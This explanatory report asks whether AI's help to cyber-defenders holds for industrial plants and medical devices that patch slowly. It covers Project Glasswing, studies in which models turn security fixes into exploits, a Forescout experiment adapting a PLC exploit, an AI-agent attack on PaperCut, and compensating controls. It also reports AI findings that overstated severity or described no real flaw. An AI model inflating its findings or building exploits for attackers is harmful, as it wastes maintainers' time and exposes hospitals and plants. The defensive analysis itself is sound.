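# Does AI's advantage to cyber-defenders disappear for systems that cannot be patched quickly?

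## How AI finds software flaws, and why plants and hospitals fix them slowly

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker can use, and an exploit is a method or program that uses it. The usual remedy is a patch, a software change that removes the flaw from each machine where someone installs it. In 2026 AI models began to find vulnerabilities much faster than people can, and they now write many of the fixes too. Many people in the field expect this to favour defenders in the end.

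Phones and web browsers usually install patches within days, with little effort from their owners. The computers that run pumps, turbines and production lines, which engineers call operational technology (OT), often wait months or years for patches. So do infusion pumps and scanners in hospitals, and some equipment is never patched. People disagree about how AI will affect the security of these systems. Some expect the defenders' advantage to vanish or even reverse, some expect defenders to gain by other means, and others doubt that patching speed ever determined how secure industrial systems were. The disagreement is largely about what happens between finding a flaw and installing its fix.

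### One flaw, from discovery towards installation

In March 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the AI company Anthropic had not released to the public, found a flaw in open62541, a free software library that manufacturers build copies of into their own products. The library implements OPC UA, a standard that industrial machines use to exchange data. An OPC UA message can carry a grid of values and the grid's dimensions, which the library multiplies to check them. But a computer stores a whole number in a fixed number of bits, so a product too large to fit wraps round to a smaller number. False dimensions can then pass the check, and the library may write to memory it should not write to. The flaw's official severity score is 8.8 out of 10.

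The finding entered Anthropic's tracker on 29 March, according to the company's public record of the case, *ANT-2026-PJV7Z0AR · open62541* (2026). The model had only examined the code. Nobody had yet triggered the flaw in a running program, and the report included no input that would do so. Trail of Bits, a security research firm, checked the finding and judged the flaw real and serious. The library's maintainers received the report on 9 April.

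The maintainers acknowledged it a month later, and Anthropic dates the patch to 22 July, 104 days after the report. Drafting a fix can be much faster. In the AI Cyber Challenge run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, AI systems patched 43 of 70 known flaws, in 45 minutes on average, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. A maintainer still has to decide whether a change is correct and whether it breaks something else. That review is more necessary for machine-written fixes because they can introduce new security risks, as The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) points out.

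Factories usually run open62541 as a library inside a controller or gateway. The maker of that product has to check whether its copy contains the flaw, merge the fix, test the result and issue an update. Abhinav Agarwal, a researcher who had reported two other flaws in the library, described this stage in a notice to a security mailing list, *o6 Automation open62541* (Agarwal, 2026). According to the notice, corrected versions of the library came out on 27 July, and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published its advisory three days later. Several product vendors were still working on their own fixes at that point. Agarwal withheld their names, so an owner would have had to ask the supplier whether a particular machine was affected.

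The last step is installing the fix, and no public record shows how many sites have done so. CISA listed critical manufacturing, energy and transportation among the relevant sectors, according to Viakoo's *Daily OT Security News* (2026), a vendor's blog. Until a site installs the fix or shields the device in some other way, the device remains vulnerable to any exploit that appears. Security people use the term "exposure window" for the time when an exploit exists and a system is still unprotected.

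AI made the first of these steps much faster. It can help with verifying the flaw and writing the fix, though the speed of those steps still depends on people. Nothing in the open62541 case suggests that AI shortened the vendors' testing or the wait for installation. The case also shows that different people can find the same flaw, as the official vulnerability records credit two other researchers, Asher Davila and Malav Vyas, with finding it.

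### The argument for a defender's advantage

The general argument that AI favors defenders begins with their ability to search for flaws first. A company has its own source code and can have a model search it before release, when no attacker has a copy of the product. The company can also fix the flaws it finds, and removing a flaw takes it away from every attacker, including any who had found it and kept it secret. An attacker who finds a flaw gains only one way in, which lasts until somebody closes it. If models find old flaws faster than programmers write new ones, the number of remaining flaws should fall.

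Anthropic built Project Glasswing on this reasoning. The project, announced on 7 April 2026, gave selected defenders Mythos Preview before models of similar skill became widely available. The first partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Cisco, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation (Anthropic, 2026). Six weeks later, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Mozilla had found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. By October, the partners' total for April to July was at least 129,000 verified flaws, The Hacker News reported.

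Firefox is close to the ideal case because one organisation owns the code, employs the people who fix it and can push fixes to its users. In the same post, Anthropic said it expects important code to end up far better hardened than it is today, but warned of an interim period in which people find vulnerabilities quickly and patch them slowly. It said that progress used to depend on how quickly people could find vulnerabilities, and now depends on how quickly they can verify, disclose and patch them.

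Glasswing's work on open-source software, which anyone may inspect and reuse, is the part that outsiders can follow. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count, which stood as follows on 2 November.

| Step | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidate flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real in that review | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
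| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

The rows are not successive subsets, because 3,225 of the reports went straight to maintainers without outside review. Only about one in eight reported flaws had a patch. Anthropic adds that a released patch may not be widely installed, so 629 is an upper limit on the number of fixes that have reached users' machines.

VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, judged the record more harshly in a November review, which Poireault (2026) covers in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. Excluding duplicates and withdrawn entries, VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and 4,866 more reported to maintainers. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Glasswing* that the 217 figure covers entries whose ledger status is "fixed", while the 629 figure covers every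 reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix. Neither includes what partners such as Microsoft or Cisco repair in their own products.

The pace of fixing looks different depending on the count used. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) stresses that only 15 ledger entries were newly marked "fixed" between early September and early November, while the number of findings grew by nearly 12,000. Anthropic's wider count of fixes rose by about 200 over the same two months, from the 421 cited in VulnCheck's earlier review, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026). Fixing therefore continued but fell further behind discovery.

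Much of the delay comes from the shortage of people who know the code, and mistaken or inflated reports take up time they could spend on real ones. Anthropic wrote in May that some maintainers had asked it to slow its reports down. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports through Glasswing. Of the 34 he had assessed by early November, 19 described no vulnerability and six were of low severity, according to Poireault. Garrity found that, among flaws rated by both Claude and maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that way.

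Companies patch their own code faster than open-source projects do. Customers of Anthropic's scanning product patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Anthropic attributed the faster pace largely to companies owning their code, since open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. It has since begun to shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them and deploying the patches. For plants and hospitals, deploying a patch is the harder of those two steps.

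### Why plants install patches slowly

Installing a patch on an industrial controller often means restarting it, and a restart can stop whatever it controls. In a plant that runs day and night, engineers save such work for a planned outage. A nuclear power station typically shuts down to refuel every 18 to 24 months, and a refinery may run for several years between major shutdowns. The time between these outages is the plant's patch cycle. If a patch arrives a week after an outage, or engineers haven't finished testing it in time, it has to wait for the next one.

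Waiting for the supplier's approval can use up part of that time. A control system commonly runs the supplier's software on an ordinary operating system such as Windows, and the supplier tests operating-system patches with its software before approving them. An owner who installs a patch without approval may lose support for the whole system. So although Microsoft releases a fix to everyone on the same day, control-system owners who don't want to risk this have to wait until the supplier approves it.

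Then the plant has to do its own testing. A programmable logic controller (PLC), the small industrial computer that reads sensors and drives equipment, must respond within fixed times, and a change that would go unnoticed on an office computer can disrupt it. Engineers want to try the patch on a spare unit, repeat the tests of any safety shutdown it might affect, and be able to restore the old version, but many sites have no duplicate system to test on. Plants also have an incentive to delay, because a bad patch can halt production immediately, while the attack it would have prevented may never come.

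Patching is harder still for old equipment, which can outlast the support for its software. The US standards agency NIST, in its *Guide to Operational Technology Security* (2023), gives a typical lifetime of 10 to 15 years for industrial components, against three to five for office computing. A CISA advisory of January 2026 on Siemens's Industrial Edge Device Kit marks older versions "No Fix Planned". In October 2026 Siemens was still preparing fixes for a module in its S7-1500 controller family. It offered protective measures for products where fixes were "not or not yet available", according to a bulletin carried by CERT@VDE, a German coordination body for industrial security. The industrial security firm Dragos found that about a quarter of industrial advisories come with neither a patch nor a mitigation.

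The software industry's disclosure customs are designed for systems that can be patched sooner. Anthropic notes that finders conventionally publish a flaw 90 days after discovering it, or about 45 days after a patch appears if that comes sooner, so that users have time to update. In the open62541 case, the finding became public 26 days after the patch. That is ample time to update a browser, but a plant with one outage a year would have been unlikely to install the patch by then.

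### Who may patch a medical device

A hospital owns its infusion pumps and scanners but generally depends on the manufacturer for changes to their software. Under US quality rules, the manufacturer must validate a software change before releasing it, by testing that the device still does its job safely. If a hospital engineer installs an operating-system patch that the manufacturer has not validated, the engineer has no such assurance. Anyone who significantly changes a device's performance, safety specifications or intended use may also take on a manufacturer's legal duties.

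Government approval is a smaller obstacle than many people think. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, does not usually require a new review for a change made solely to strengthen cybersecurity. When a vulnerability creates an uncontrolled risk of harm to patients, FDA guidance calls for the manufacturer to tell customers within 30 days of learning of it and to fix it within 60.

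Congress went further for new devices. Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, in force since March 2023, applies to devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to cyber threats. To market one, a manufacturer must submit a list of its software components and a plan for finding and dealing with vulnerabilities after sale. The manufacturer must also make patches available on a regular, justified cycle for known unacceptable vulnerabilities, and as soon as possible for critical ones that could cause uncontrolled risks. If a library had a flaw like the one in open62541, a hospital could use the component lists to see which of its devices contain that library.

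The law does not cover devices whose makers applied before it took effect, unless a later change requires a new application. It also requires manufacturers to supply patches but does not require hospitals to install them. Someone still has to find each device, take it out of use and update it. According to a notice about a federally funded hospital security project in DAIC (2026), a cardiology trade publication, hospitals are slow to update devices because security teams are understaffed and clinical staff put updates off for fear of disrupting their work.

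The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, to which the FDA belongs, defines a legacy device as one that cannot be reasonably protected against current cybersecurity threats. Age alone does not decide this, so a five-year-old monitor can be a legacy device if its operating system is no longer maintained. Under the forum's scheme, the manufacturer announces in advance when support will end, and after that date responsibility for the device's security passes largely to the hospital. The hospital can then replace the device, isolate it from the network or accept the risk, which ultimately falls on patients.

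### How long the delays last

Good measurements of the final stage are scarce. The US health research agency ARPA-H states that health care technology "can take over a year to patch at scale", while vendors of consumer products take days or weeks. This broad description does not separate the time manufacturers spend producing a patch from the time hospitals spend installing it, and the two delays would call for different remedies.

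The figure for industrial equipment is older but firmer. *Characterizing and Modeling Patching Practices of Industrial Control Systems* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2017) tracked the software versions running on more than 100,000 industrial devices reachable from the internet. Fewer than 30% had moved to a patched version within 60 days of a vulnerability's disclosure. The sample leaves out equipment kept off the internet, which is harder for attackers to reach but may also wait longer for updates. The study also counts only the time after disclosure. In the open62541 case, 120 days passed between the model's finding and the corrected releases, and the product makers had still not finished their own part.

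## The case that the defenders' advantage disappears

People who think AI won't help defend industrial plants and hospitals start from the point that a fix doesn't protect a system until someone can install it. The security technologist Bruce Schneier and the computer scientist Barath Raghavan set out the distinction behind this argument in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* (April 2026), where they sort systems by how easily people can verify that a suspected flaw is real and how easily they can patch it.

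The operator of an ordinary cloud web application can test a suspected flaw and update the application quickly. In large cloud platforms, thousands of services interact, which makes it hard to tell a real flaw from a false alarm. Flaws in industrial equipment and internet-connected appliances are easy to find and fairly easy to verify, but these devices are "harder or impossible to patch".

When a system cannot be patched, better ways of finding flaws help attackers more than owners, because attackers learn of more ways in while owners can fix few of the problems they find. Schneier and Raghavan think AI will favour the defence "eventually, probably", especially for systems that are easy to patch and verify. Before that there may be "a few years of constant hacks", because cars, electrical transformers and old banking systems will not all get patches in time. For equipment that cannot be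 patched, they recommend a strict and constantly updated firewall.

People who protect industrial systems worry more about those years. Moreno Carullo, the founder and chief technical officer of the OT security company Nozomi Networks, argues in *AI Just Changed Vulnerability Discovery Forever* that any tool for finding flaws on an industrial scale helps attackers as well as defenders. Defenders have the advantage if they can act on the findings first, but in a plant a patch may need a planned outage, "if it's possible at all". Carullo is enthusiastic about the AI tools themselves, but also objected that Project Glasswing's founding partners came from office and cloud computing. That objection is now out of date because Nozomi joined the project in July, according to Willing (2026), in *Nozomi Networks Joins Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*.

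Solsona Zea, Moreno González and Stockinger (2026), of the engineering firm infraone, argue in *You Can't Patch a Running Plant* that the pace of patching in plants "cannot match" the speed at which AI finds flaws. They accept that AI will speed up the writing of patches, and call this a real benefit. But they describe sites with Windows XP on supervisory servers and 2009 firmware in the controllers. They expect that as industrial suppliers use Mythos Preview on their own products, many critical firmware updates will arrive at once for devices that cannot go offline. Engineers would then have to choose which updates to test in time for the next outage.

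Nozomi sells monitoring for industrial networks and infraone sells security engineering for plants, so both stand to gain customers if owners conclude that patches will not protect them. Their description of the constraints is still sound because it matches NIST's guidance and Siemens's own notices about products that have no fix.

Greg Garcia, who has no product to sell, makes a similar point about health care. Garcia directs the cybersecurity working group of the Health Sector Coordinating Council, which *Aging Technology, Emerging Threats* (Garcia, 2025) describes as a government-recognised council of more than 490 health organisations, companies and agencies. Garcia told Alyx Arnett of the trade magazine 24x7 that a device nobody can patch, update or work around is "just target practice for the hackers". Garcia was speaking about old devices in general, and mentioned AI only as a way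 to write convincing phishing emails. Denise Anderson, who heads an organisation through which health companies share information about threats, applies the argument to AI in Health-ISAC's *Mythos-Like AI Tools Raising Healthcare Cyber Stakes*. Anderson expects Mythos to make finding and exploiting flaws much faster, and counts legacy systems among the biggest risks.

### Counting exposed days

The exposure window is the number of days from when an exploit exists until the owner installs the fix, or zero if the owner installs the fix first. Suppose the manufacturer publishes the fix on day 0. Dragos put the median time from disclosure to a public exploit at 24 days in 2025, as Sivesind (2026) reports in *OT/ICS Report*, so the first row below uses day 24. The second row assumes that AI produces an exploit on day 1. The installation days are illustrative: day 3 for a browser that updates itself,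 and day 300 for a plant that waits for its next outage.

| | Browser, updated on day 3 | Plant, updated on day 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit on day 24 | 0 days exposed | 276 days exposed |
| Exploit on day 1 | 2 days exposed | 299 days exposed |

A faster fix barely helps the plant. If AI gets the fix out 60 days sooner, the plant still installs it during the outage on day 300, unless the fix now arrives in time for an earlier outage. An exploit that appears on day 24 for reasons unrelated to the fix still leaves the plant exposed for 276 days. But if attackers build the exploit from the fix itself, one day after its release, the plant's exposure also begins 60 days sooner and lasts 359 days instead of 299.

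A faster exploit, though, lengthens the plant's exposure by less than the warnings suggest. It adds 23 days to a window of 276, or about 8%, because the plant was already exposed for most of the year. The number of flaws that have exploits could matter far more. A flaw without an exploit has a window of zero, however long the plant waits to patch it, and most flaws never get an exploit. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that for every 1,000 vulnerabilities published in the first half of 2026, VulnCheck learned of about 14 that attackers had newly begun to exploit. If cheap AI doubled the share of the plant's flaws that have exploits, its total of exposed days would roughly double too.

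Specialised equipment may lose the most protection if AI makes software easier to study. Medcrypt's *What an AI-Discovered Zero-Day Means for Medical Device Security* (2026) argues that attackers have mostly left niche software alone because studying it took too much effort for so few targets, and that AI could reduce that effort. Medcrypt, which sells security to device makers, presents this as a possibility to prepare for rather than a forecast.

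### How a published fix can help an attacker

In a stronger version of the argument, fixing the flaws that AI finds harms operators who patch slowly. When a manufacturer publishes a fix, an attacker can compare the program before and after, work out what the change prevents, and attack machines that still run the old version. Each fix for a flaw found by AI would then show attackers how to attack the plants that have not installed it.

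Anthropic researchers Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) say in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* that as exploits get cheaper, industrial control systems and medical devices will become "even more exposed". Scarce experts used to need weeks to compare software before and after a patch and find the flaw it fixed. The WannaCry ransomware struck in 2017, 59 days after Microsoft published the fix, and infected 1,200 diagnostic devices, by Arnett's count.

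To test how much faster AI could do this work, Xiao and colleagues gave several Claude models 18 security fixes for the part of Firefox that runs scripts in web pages. Each model received the code change and the program before and after it, but no description of the flaw and no internet access. For 14 of the 18 fixes, Mythos Preview found an input that crashed only the old version. It turned eight of those crashes into exploits that ran code outside the script engine's restrictions. The first exploit took just under an hour, and all eight took about 12 hours. Mozilla had added the fix used to create the first exploit to its public source code 18 days before it released the Firefox version that contained the fix.

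Keeping the source code secret gave limited protection. The same team gave Mythos Preview 21 compiled fixes for the core of Windows and Microsoft's short public notices. The model built eight exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, for $15,700 in total, or about $2,000 each. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws "less likely" or "unlikely" to be exploited. The model triggered 13 of those 14 and gained full control through one rated "unlikely". A plant that uses such ratings to choose patches for its next outage may therefore skip some that it needs.

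These tests covered only part of an attack. The Firefox exploits worked on the script engine outside the full browser, and the Windows exploits require the attacker to already have an account on the machine. The attacker must also find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. Mythos Preview was much better at building exploits than Anthropic's public models. The best of those, Opus 4.8, built two Firefox exploits and no complete Windows exploit, even with its safeguards switched off.

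In *Patch-to-PoC* (2026), university researchers Pu, Li and colleagues measured the earlier step, in which a model uses a fix to trigger the flaw. They gave an OpenAI model the fixes for 100 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system. The model triggered 56 of them in a single run, at an average of 19 minutes and $4 per flaw, failures included. It produced crashes, which an attacker would still have to turn into exploits. Published vulnerability reports are also a useful source. The system described in *PoCGen* (2025) used them to build working test exploits for 76 of 126 vulnerabilities in JavaScript packages, at about 11 minutes an attempt.

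Pu and colleagues also describe a delay that adds to the risk for anyone who depends on shared code. A Linux fix is public as soon as it enters the main version, but it often takes dozens of days to reach the versions that other organisations maintain for their users. Factories that use the open62541 library were in a similar position in July, when attackers could study its fix before some factories had anything to install.

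### What attackers have done with fixes so far

Attackers are already using AI this way, though the known cases involve ordinary business software. In November 2026, Google's threat researchers described an AI framework that attackers used to turn patches into exploits without human help (Riley, 2026, *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*). The framework monitored popular web applications for security updates and launched the resulting exploits automatically (Faisal, 2026, *Google Says AI Agents Now Turn Patches Into Working Exploits*).

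At the end of August, one person set a few hundred AI agents to attack PaperCut, a print-management program, through two flaws that had become public four days earlier. The agents wrote the exploits and broke into a first victim in under four hours. The security company GreyNoise eventually counted 395 compromised organisations in 48 countries. Half were schools. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), an article for a venture-capital firm, retells the case and adds that the agents ran on a cheap model that anyone can download, so attackers evidently do not need Mythos Preview for easier targets.

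The overall counts are less clear. Google found 141 vulnerabilities that were both made public and attacked between January and August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025 (Greig, 2026, *Google*). Google attributes the rise to attackers quickly building exploits for high-risk flaws, and says they may be using AI to analyse patches. VulnCheck, which counts more broadly, found no surge in early attacks. Garrity reports that attackers exploited roughly 200 vulnerabilities within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, about as many as in 2024 and 2025. They had exploited 14 of the 1,061 flaws found with AI's help, about the same rate as for all flaws.

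VulnCheck found that the median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days. For a plant that installs its fix on day 300, that would lengthen the exposure window from 180 days to 220. But 80 days is far longer than the hours a model takes to turn a fix into an attack in a laboratory, which suggests that attackers could have used many more fixes than they did. VulnCheck's data stop in June, before the PaperCut attack, and evidence of an attack often surfaces long afterwards. The data are also weak evidence about plants, because a third of the exploited flaws were in software for managing websites.

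### Whether attackers would have found the flaw anyway

Publishing a fix does not necessarily harm the plant, even if attackers use it. They learned nothing from it if they already knew of the flaw. If they would have found the flaw a few months later, publication brought the danger forward by those months. The fix also comes with a warning, so the owner can protect the device before installing the patch, using a compensating control such as a firewall rule.

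The table below shows how many days the plant is exposed under these conditions, up to day 300, assuming that attackers build an exploit one day after a fix appears, that the owner learns of the flaw only through publication, and that any control works completely.

| | Attackers would never have found the flaw | Attackers would have had an exploit on day 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody publishes a fix | 0 days | 200 days, and still exposed |
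| Fix published, plant waits until day 300 | 299 days | 299 days |
| Fix published, control in place by day 10 | 9 days | 9 days |

Publication leaves a plant that does nothing until its outage worse off in both columns, at least until day 300. After that, the fix protects the plant from this flaw, whereas without a fix it might stay exposed for years. A plant that puts a control in place by day 10 cuts its exposure from 299 days to 9. It loses slightly from publication if attackers would never have found the flaw, but gains a lot if they would have found it by day 100. The claim that fixes harm slow patchers therefore holds best for owners who ignore the warning or have no control that would work.

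Nobody can observe what attackers would have found without a given fix, but there is some indirect evidence. VulnCheck found that 23.43% of the flaws first known to be exploited in early 2026 were attacked on or before the day they were published, so the published fix cannot have helped the first attackers in most of those cases. In October, word of two critical flaws in the web language PHP leaked early. Ezra and Zhang report that attack attempts reached Amazon's decoy servers 12 hours before the fix arrived.

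A hint about a flaw may now be enough for AI to find an exploit. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes an open-source developer whose AI agents found one from a rough idea of the flaw, before the public patch was available. According to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*, the security researcher Himanshu Anand argues that someone who finds a flaw can no longer assume nobody else has found it. The open62541 flaw, which two people and a model found separately, fits his argument. If he is right, holding back a fix would give plants less time than it once did.

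Yet more than three quarters of the exploited flaws in VulnCheck's data had no known attack until after they were published. Some attackers may have found these flaws on their own, but publication probably helped many of them. It may help attackers even more with industrial equipment, because few of them study its software and a fix could be what first alerts them to a flaw. This extra help should shrink as AI makes it easier to search unusual software directly.

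### Moving an exploit from one controller to another

All the laboratory tests described above used browsers, operating systems or web packages, so they do not show how well AI can attack a PLC. Forescout, another company that sells OT protection, ran a more relevant experiment, which became public around the start of September 2026. Its researchers had a working exploit for one PLC and tested whether Claude could adapt it to a similar model from the same manufacturer. They gave Claude the original exploit, the second controller's firmware and access to the physical device. Neither the researchers nor Claude had the source code or a tool for watching the program run inside the controller.

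Claude crashed the second controller after some false starts, but taking control of it was much harder. Claude spent several sessions on wrong hypotheses. The researchers then switched to a more capable Claude model, pointed it to the relevant part of the firmware and helped it interpret the code. The final stage took 8 hours and 32 minutes, spread over several days, and cost about $536 in model fees. That total excludes the earlier stages and the researchers' time. Once the main obstacle was solved, Claude wrote two working versions of the exploit in 12 minutes.

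The team then asked Claude to extend the exploit into a program for controlling the PLC remotely. One of its attempts permanently destroyed the controller. That might not matter to an attacker who wants to cause damage, but one who wants to alter a process unnoticed would have lost the device they needed. Forescout concedes that the same researcher might have adapted the original exploit faster and more cheaply without AI, and kept the controller working.

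The experiment probably understates what the best models can do, because it used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Each built one exploit in Xiao and colleagues' Firefox test, while Mythos Preview built eight. But the experiment was also easier than most attackers' task, because Claude started from a working exploit and did not have to derive one from a supplier's fix. Forescout is mainly concerned about what happens when models need less help. An attacker could then adapt one exploit to many related controllers at once, and flaws that nobody had thought worth exploiting could leave plants exposed for hundreds of days.

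For now, Forescout expects this kind of attack to be less attractive than easier ones because of the cost, difficulty and expertise involved. It cites recent attacks on US water facilities, where attackers disrupted operations through internet-connected PLCs without needing a sophisticated exploit.

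## The case that defenders gain even without quick patches

Those who think defenders still gain agree that a fix does nothing for a plant or hospital until someone installs it. But they argue that AI can also speed up the slow stages between writing a fix and installing it, or protect a device well enough that the fix can wait. Their confidence comes partly from a US government contest in which AI systems repaired software without human help.

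### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA ran the AI Cyber Challenge for two years, with the health research agency ARPA-H as a partner, and held the final in August 2025. The organisers planted flaws in real open-source programs written in C and Java. Seven teams entered autonomous systems that had to find the flaws, prove they were real, write patches and match each patch to its flaw. They also had to assess bug reports, and the scoring favoured fast patches.

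Together, the systems in the final found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), in 45 minutes on average, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). At the semifinal a year earlier, they had found 37% of the planted flaws and patched 25%. DARPA first announced that the final had 70 planted flaws, but later corrected the number. The systems also found 18 real flaws that had not been planted, and wrote patches for 11 of them.

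DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task. In its presentation, it counted a proof that a flaw exists, a patch, an assessed bug report or a bundle of these as one completed task, so $152 is not the price of a patch. The teams spent $359,000 in total on computing and language models, or about $6,600 for each of the 43 planted and 11 real flaws they patched. That figure includes the cost of searching for flaws and of several teams working on the same ones.

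All 11 patches for real flaws were in Java programs. The systems found six real flaws in C code and patched none of them, although they did about equally well in both languages on the planted flaws. Six is a small sample, but the result matters because C is the usual language for software inside industrial and medical devices, such as the open62541 library.

DARPA wanted the contest to help people patch flaws "nearly as quickly as they're found". ARPA-H committed $20 million to the prizes and to putting the technology to use, according to ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care*. The two agencies then added $1.4 million for teams that built their tools into real infrastructure software, including hospital systems. Jennifer Roberts, a senior ARPA-H official, hoped the tools would help make ransomware attacks on hospitals "a thing of the past", according to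 The Record's *AI Cyber Challenge winners at DEF CON 2025* (2025).

The contest alone can't support that hope, because it measured how well the systems wrote fixes but didn't cover installing them. No team had to persuade a manufacturer to approve a patch or take an infusion pump out of use to update it. The systems also had the source code (the human-readable form of a program), which hospitals and plants rarely have for their devices.

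### Testing a patch on a copy

For plants with no spare system to test patches on, AI might build a copy in software. In his April 2026 essay *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, Schneier suggests that AI could write patches and test them in "some AI-generated twin environment". If that works, he expects defenders to gain the advantage, and if it doesn't, attackers still have time to exploit flaws before they are patched. Schneier leaves open whether it will work, and he is less confident in AI's ability to patch flaws than to find them, because patching often takes a broader understanding of the system.

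ARPA-H is trying to build such a copy for hospitals through its UPGRADE programme. According to ARPA-H, the software would probe a digital model of the hospital for weaknesses, obtain or write a fix for any it found, test the fix in the model and then install it on the real devices with as little interruption as possible. One team, at Northeastern University, is modelling the devices of an entire hospital system. Another plans to simulate how staff use the devices, so that a hospital can estimate how patching one would affect patient care, according to Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt researchers receive funding for ARPA-H UPGRADE project to protect medical devices* (2026).

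The programme has ten teams and up to $43 million. It aims to let hospitals secure equipment in "days instead of months", according to ARPA-H's *UPGRADE launches to fortify medical devices against cyber threats*. That is still a goal. DAIC reported that the agreement Siemens Healthineers announced in June 2026 was for research, and Galois, which leads another team, describes a hackathon in which the teams worked on problems modelled on real hospitals.

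A good copy of the system would shorten testing. Like a faster fix, though, this helps a plant only if it makes the patch ready in time for an earlier outage. The copy must also reproduce whatever the patch might break, and small timing errors in a controller are hard to model. In hospitals, the manufacturer would still have to validate the change. Schneier notes that letting customers patch for themselves would raise questions of compatibility and liability that technology cannot settle.

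### Changing a few bytes of an old program

For some old equipment, nobody still has the source code or the tools that turned it into a working program. Engineers then have to repair the binary, the machine instructions that the device runs. They work out its structure, alter it by hand and test the result. DARPA (2019), explaining its Assured Micropatching programme, said this process gives "minimal assurances" that the system will still work.

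A micropatch changes as few bytes of the binary as possible. One set of tools helps an engineer find and understand the faulty part. The engineer writes the correction in readable code, and another tool translates it and fits it into the existing program. A third tool then compares the old and new versions and tries to prove mathematically that nothing else has changed. Draper's *How to Deal with Legacy Software Vulnerabilities* describes a toolset that does the last two steps and produces evidence for recertifying the equipment. If the proof succeeds, engineers can concentrate on one small change, whereas an ordinary update may alter much of a program and require them to retest much of it.

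DARPA's *Assured MicroPatching (AMP) Program* (2025) reports that these proofs cut the time to test and deploy a patched system from months to days. The programme's partners included the engine maker Cummins, NASA and the US Army's centre for ground vehicles. But DARPA built the tools for military systems, and the Defense Department has more say over changes to its own equipment than a hospital does over a leased scanner.

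Most of these methods are older than today's language models and rely on formal logic. But they could make AI more useful by filtering out bad fixes that a model writes. Among the UPGRADE teams, Trail of Bits is building an AI system that creates several different remedies for each flaw and checks them, and Aarno Labs is working on automatically generated fixes that come with proofs.

### The Contec patient monitor

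Aarno Labs had already used its tools on a real device, the Contec CMS8000. This bedside monitor shows a patient's vital signs and can send them over a network to a central station. Englert, in the trade magazine TechNation, dates its launch to around 2005. With ARPA-H funding, the technology company STR and its partners examined the monitor's built-in software and found serious flaws. STR's *AMdP* credits automated analysis tools and does not mention a language model, so the case concerns automation in general rather than today's AI in particular.

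The FDA and CISA published warnings about the Contec CMS8000 patient monitor on 30 January 2025. According to CISA's *ICS Medical Advisory* (2025), an attacker could run code on a monitor by sending it specially formed messages, and could possibly attack every vulnerable monitor on a shared network at once. The monitor could also send patient data to an unknown outside address. CISA's *Contec CMS8000 Contains a Backdoor* (2025) warned that a malfunctioning monitor could lead staff to respond wrongly to a patient's vital signs. *Do the CONTEC CMS8000 Patient Monitors Contain a Chinese Backdoor?*, by the security company Claroty, disputes the word "backdoor" and argues that insecure design was the most likely cause, but agrees that the monitor put patients and hospital networks at great risk.

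No software patch existed at the time, according to The Record's *FDA, CISA warn of backdoor in popular patient monitor*, and CISA advised hospitals to take the monitors off their networks. The researchers wrote their own patch and gave it to Contec and the regulators, according to Binary Ninja, whose software the project used. Contec's own patch, which appears in an FDA update of 2 July, removes networking altogether, so staff can read the vital signs only when they are with the patient. In *Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities with Certain Patient Monitors from Contec and Epsimed* (2025), FDA also told health care providers not to install the patch themselves, because installation requires specialised expertise.

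Those who think defenders still gain can point out that the researchers found these flaws before anyone knew of an attack that used them. Hospitals could also protect themselves without the patch. Disconnecting the monitors on 31 January gave a hospital much the same protection as the patch did five months later, and both removed the same function, so the warning was more useful than the patch.

But the case also supports the pessimists. Better AI would have changed little for hospitals, because finding the flaws and writing a patch did not cause the delay. Claroty had demonstrated an attack on the monitor at its own conference in 2022, according to SecurityBrief UK, more than two years before the official warnings. Even with the researchers' patch, hospitals had to wait for Contec, and wards that relied on a central station had to find another way to watch their patients.

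### Blocking attacks before they reach the device

Disconnecting a device is the crudest compensating control. Most plants can't do without their networks, so they need something more selective. In *Securing the unpatchable in an age of AI-driven vulnerabilities*, Lee (2026) recommends three measures for devices that nobody can patch. Lee works for Talos, the security research arm of the network company Cisco.

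The owner first lists the vulnerable devices, which are often easy to recognise by their network traffic. The owner then puts each one on a small private network that only authorised machines can reach. This is called micro-segmentation, and it suits industrial equipment because a controller usually exchanges data with only a few other machines. The last step is virtual patching, in which a firewall in front of the device inspects the remaining traffic and blocks anything that matches a known way of exploiting a flaw.

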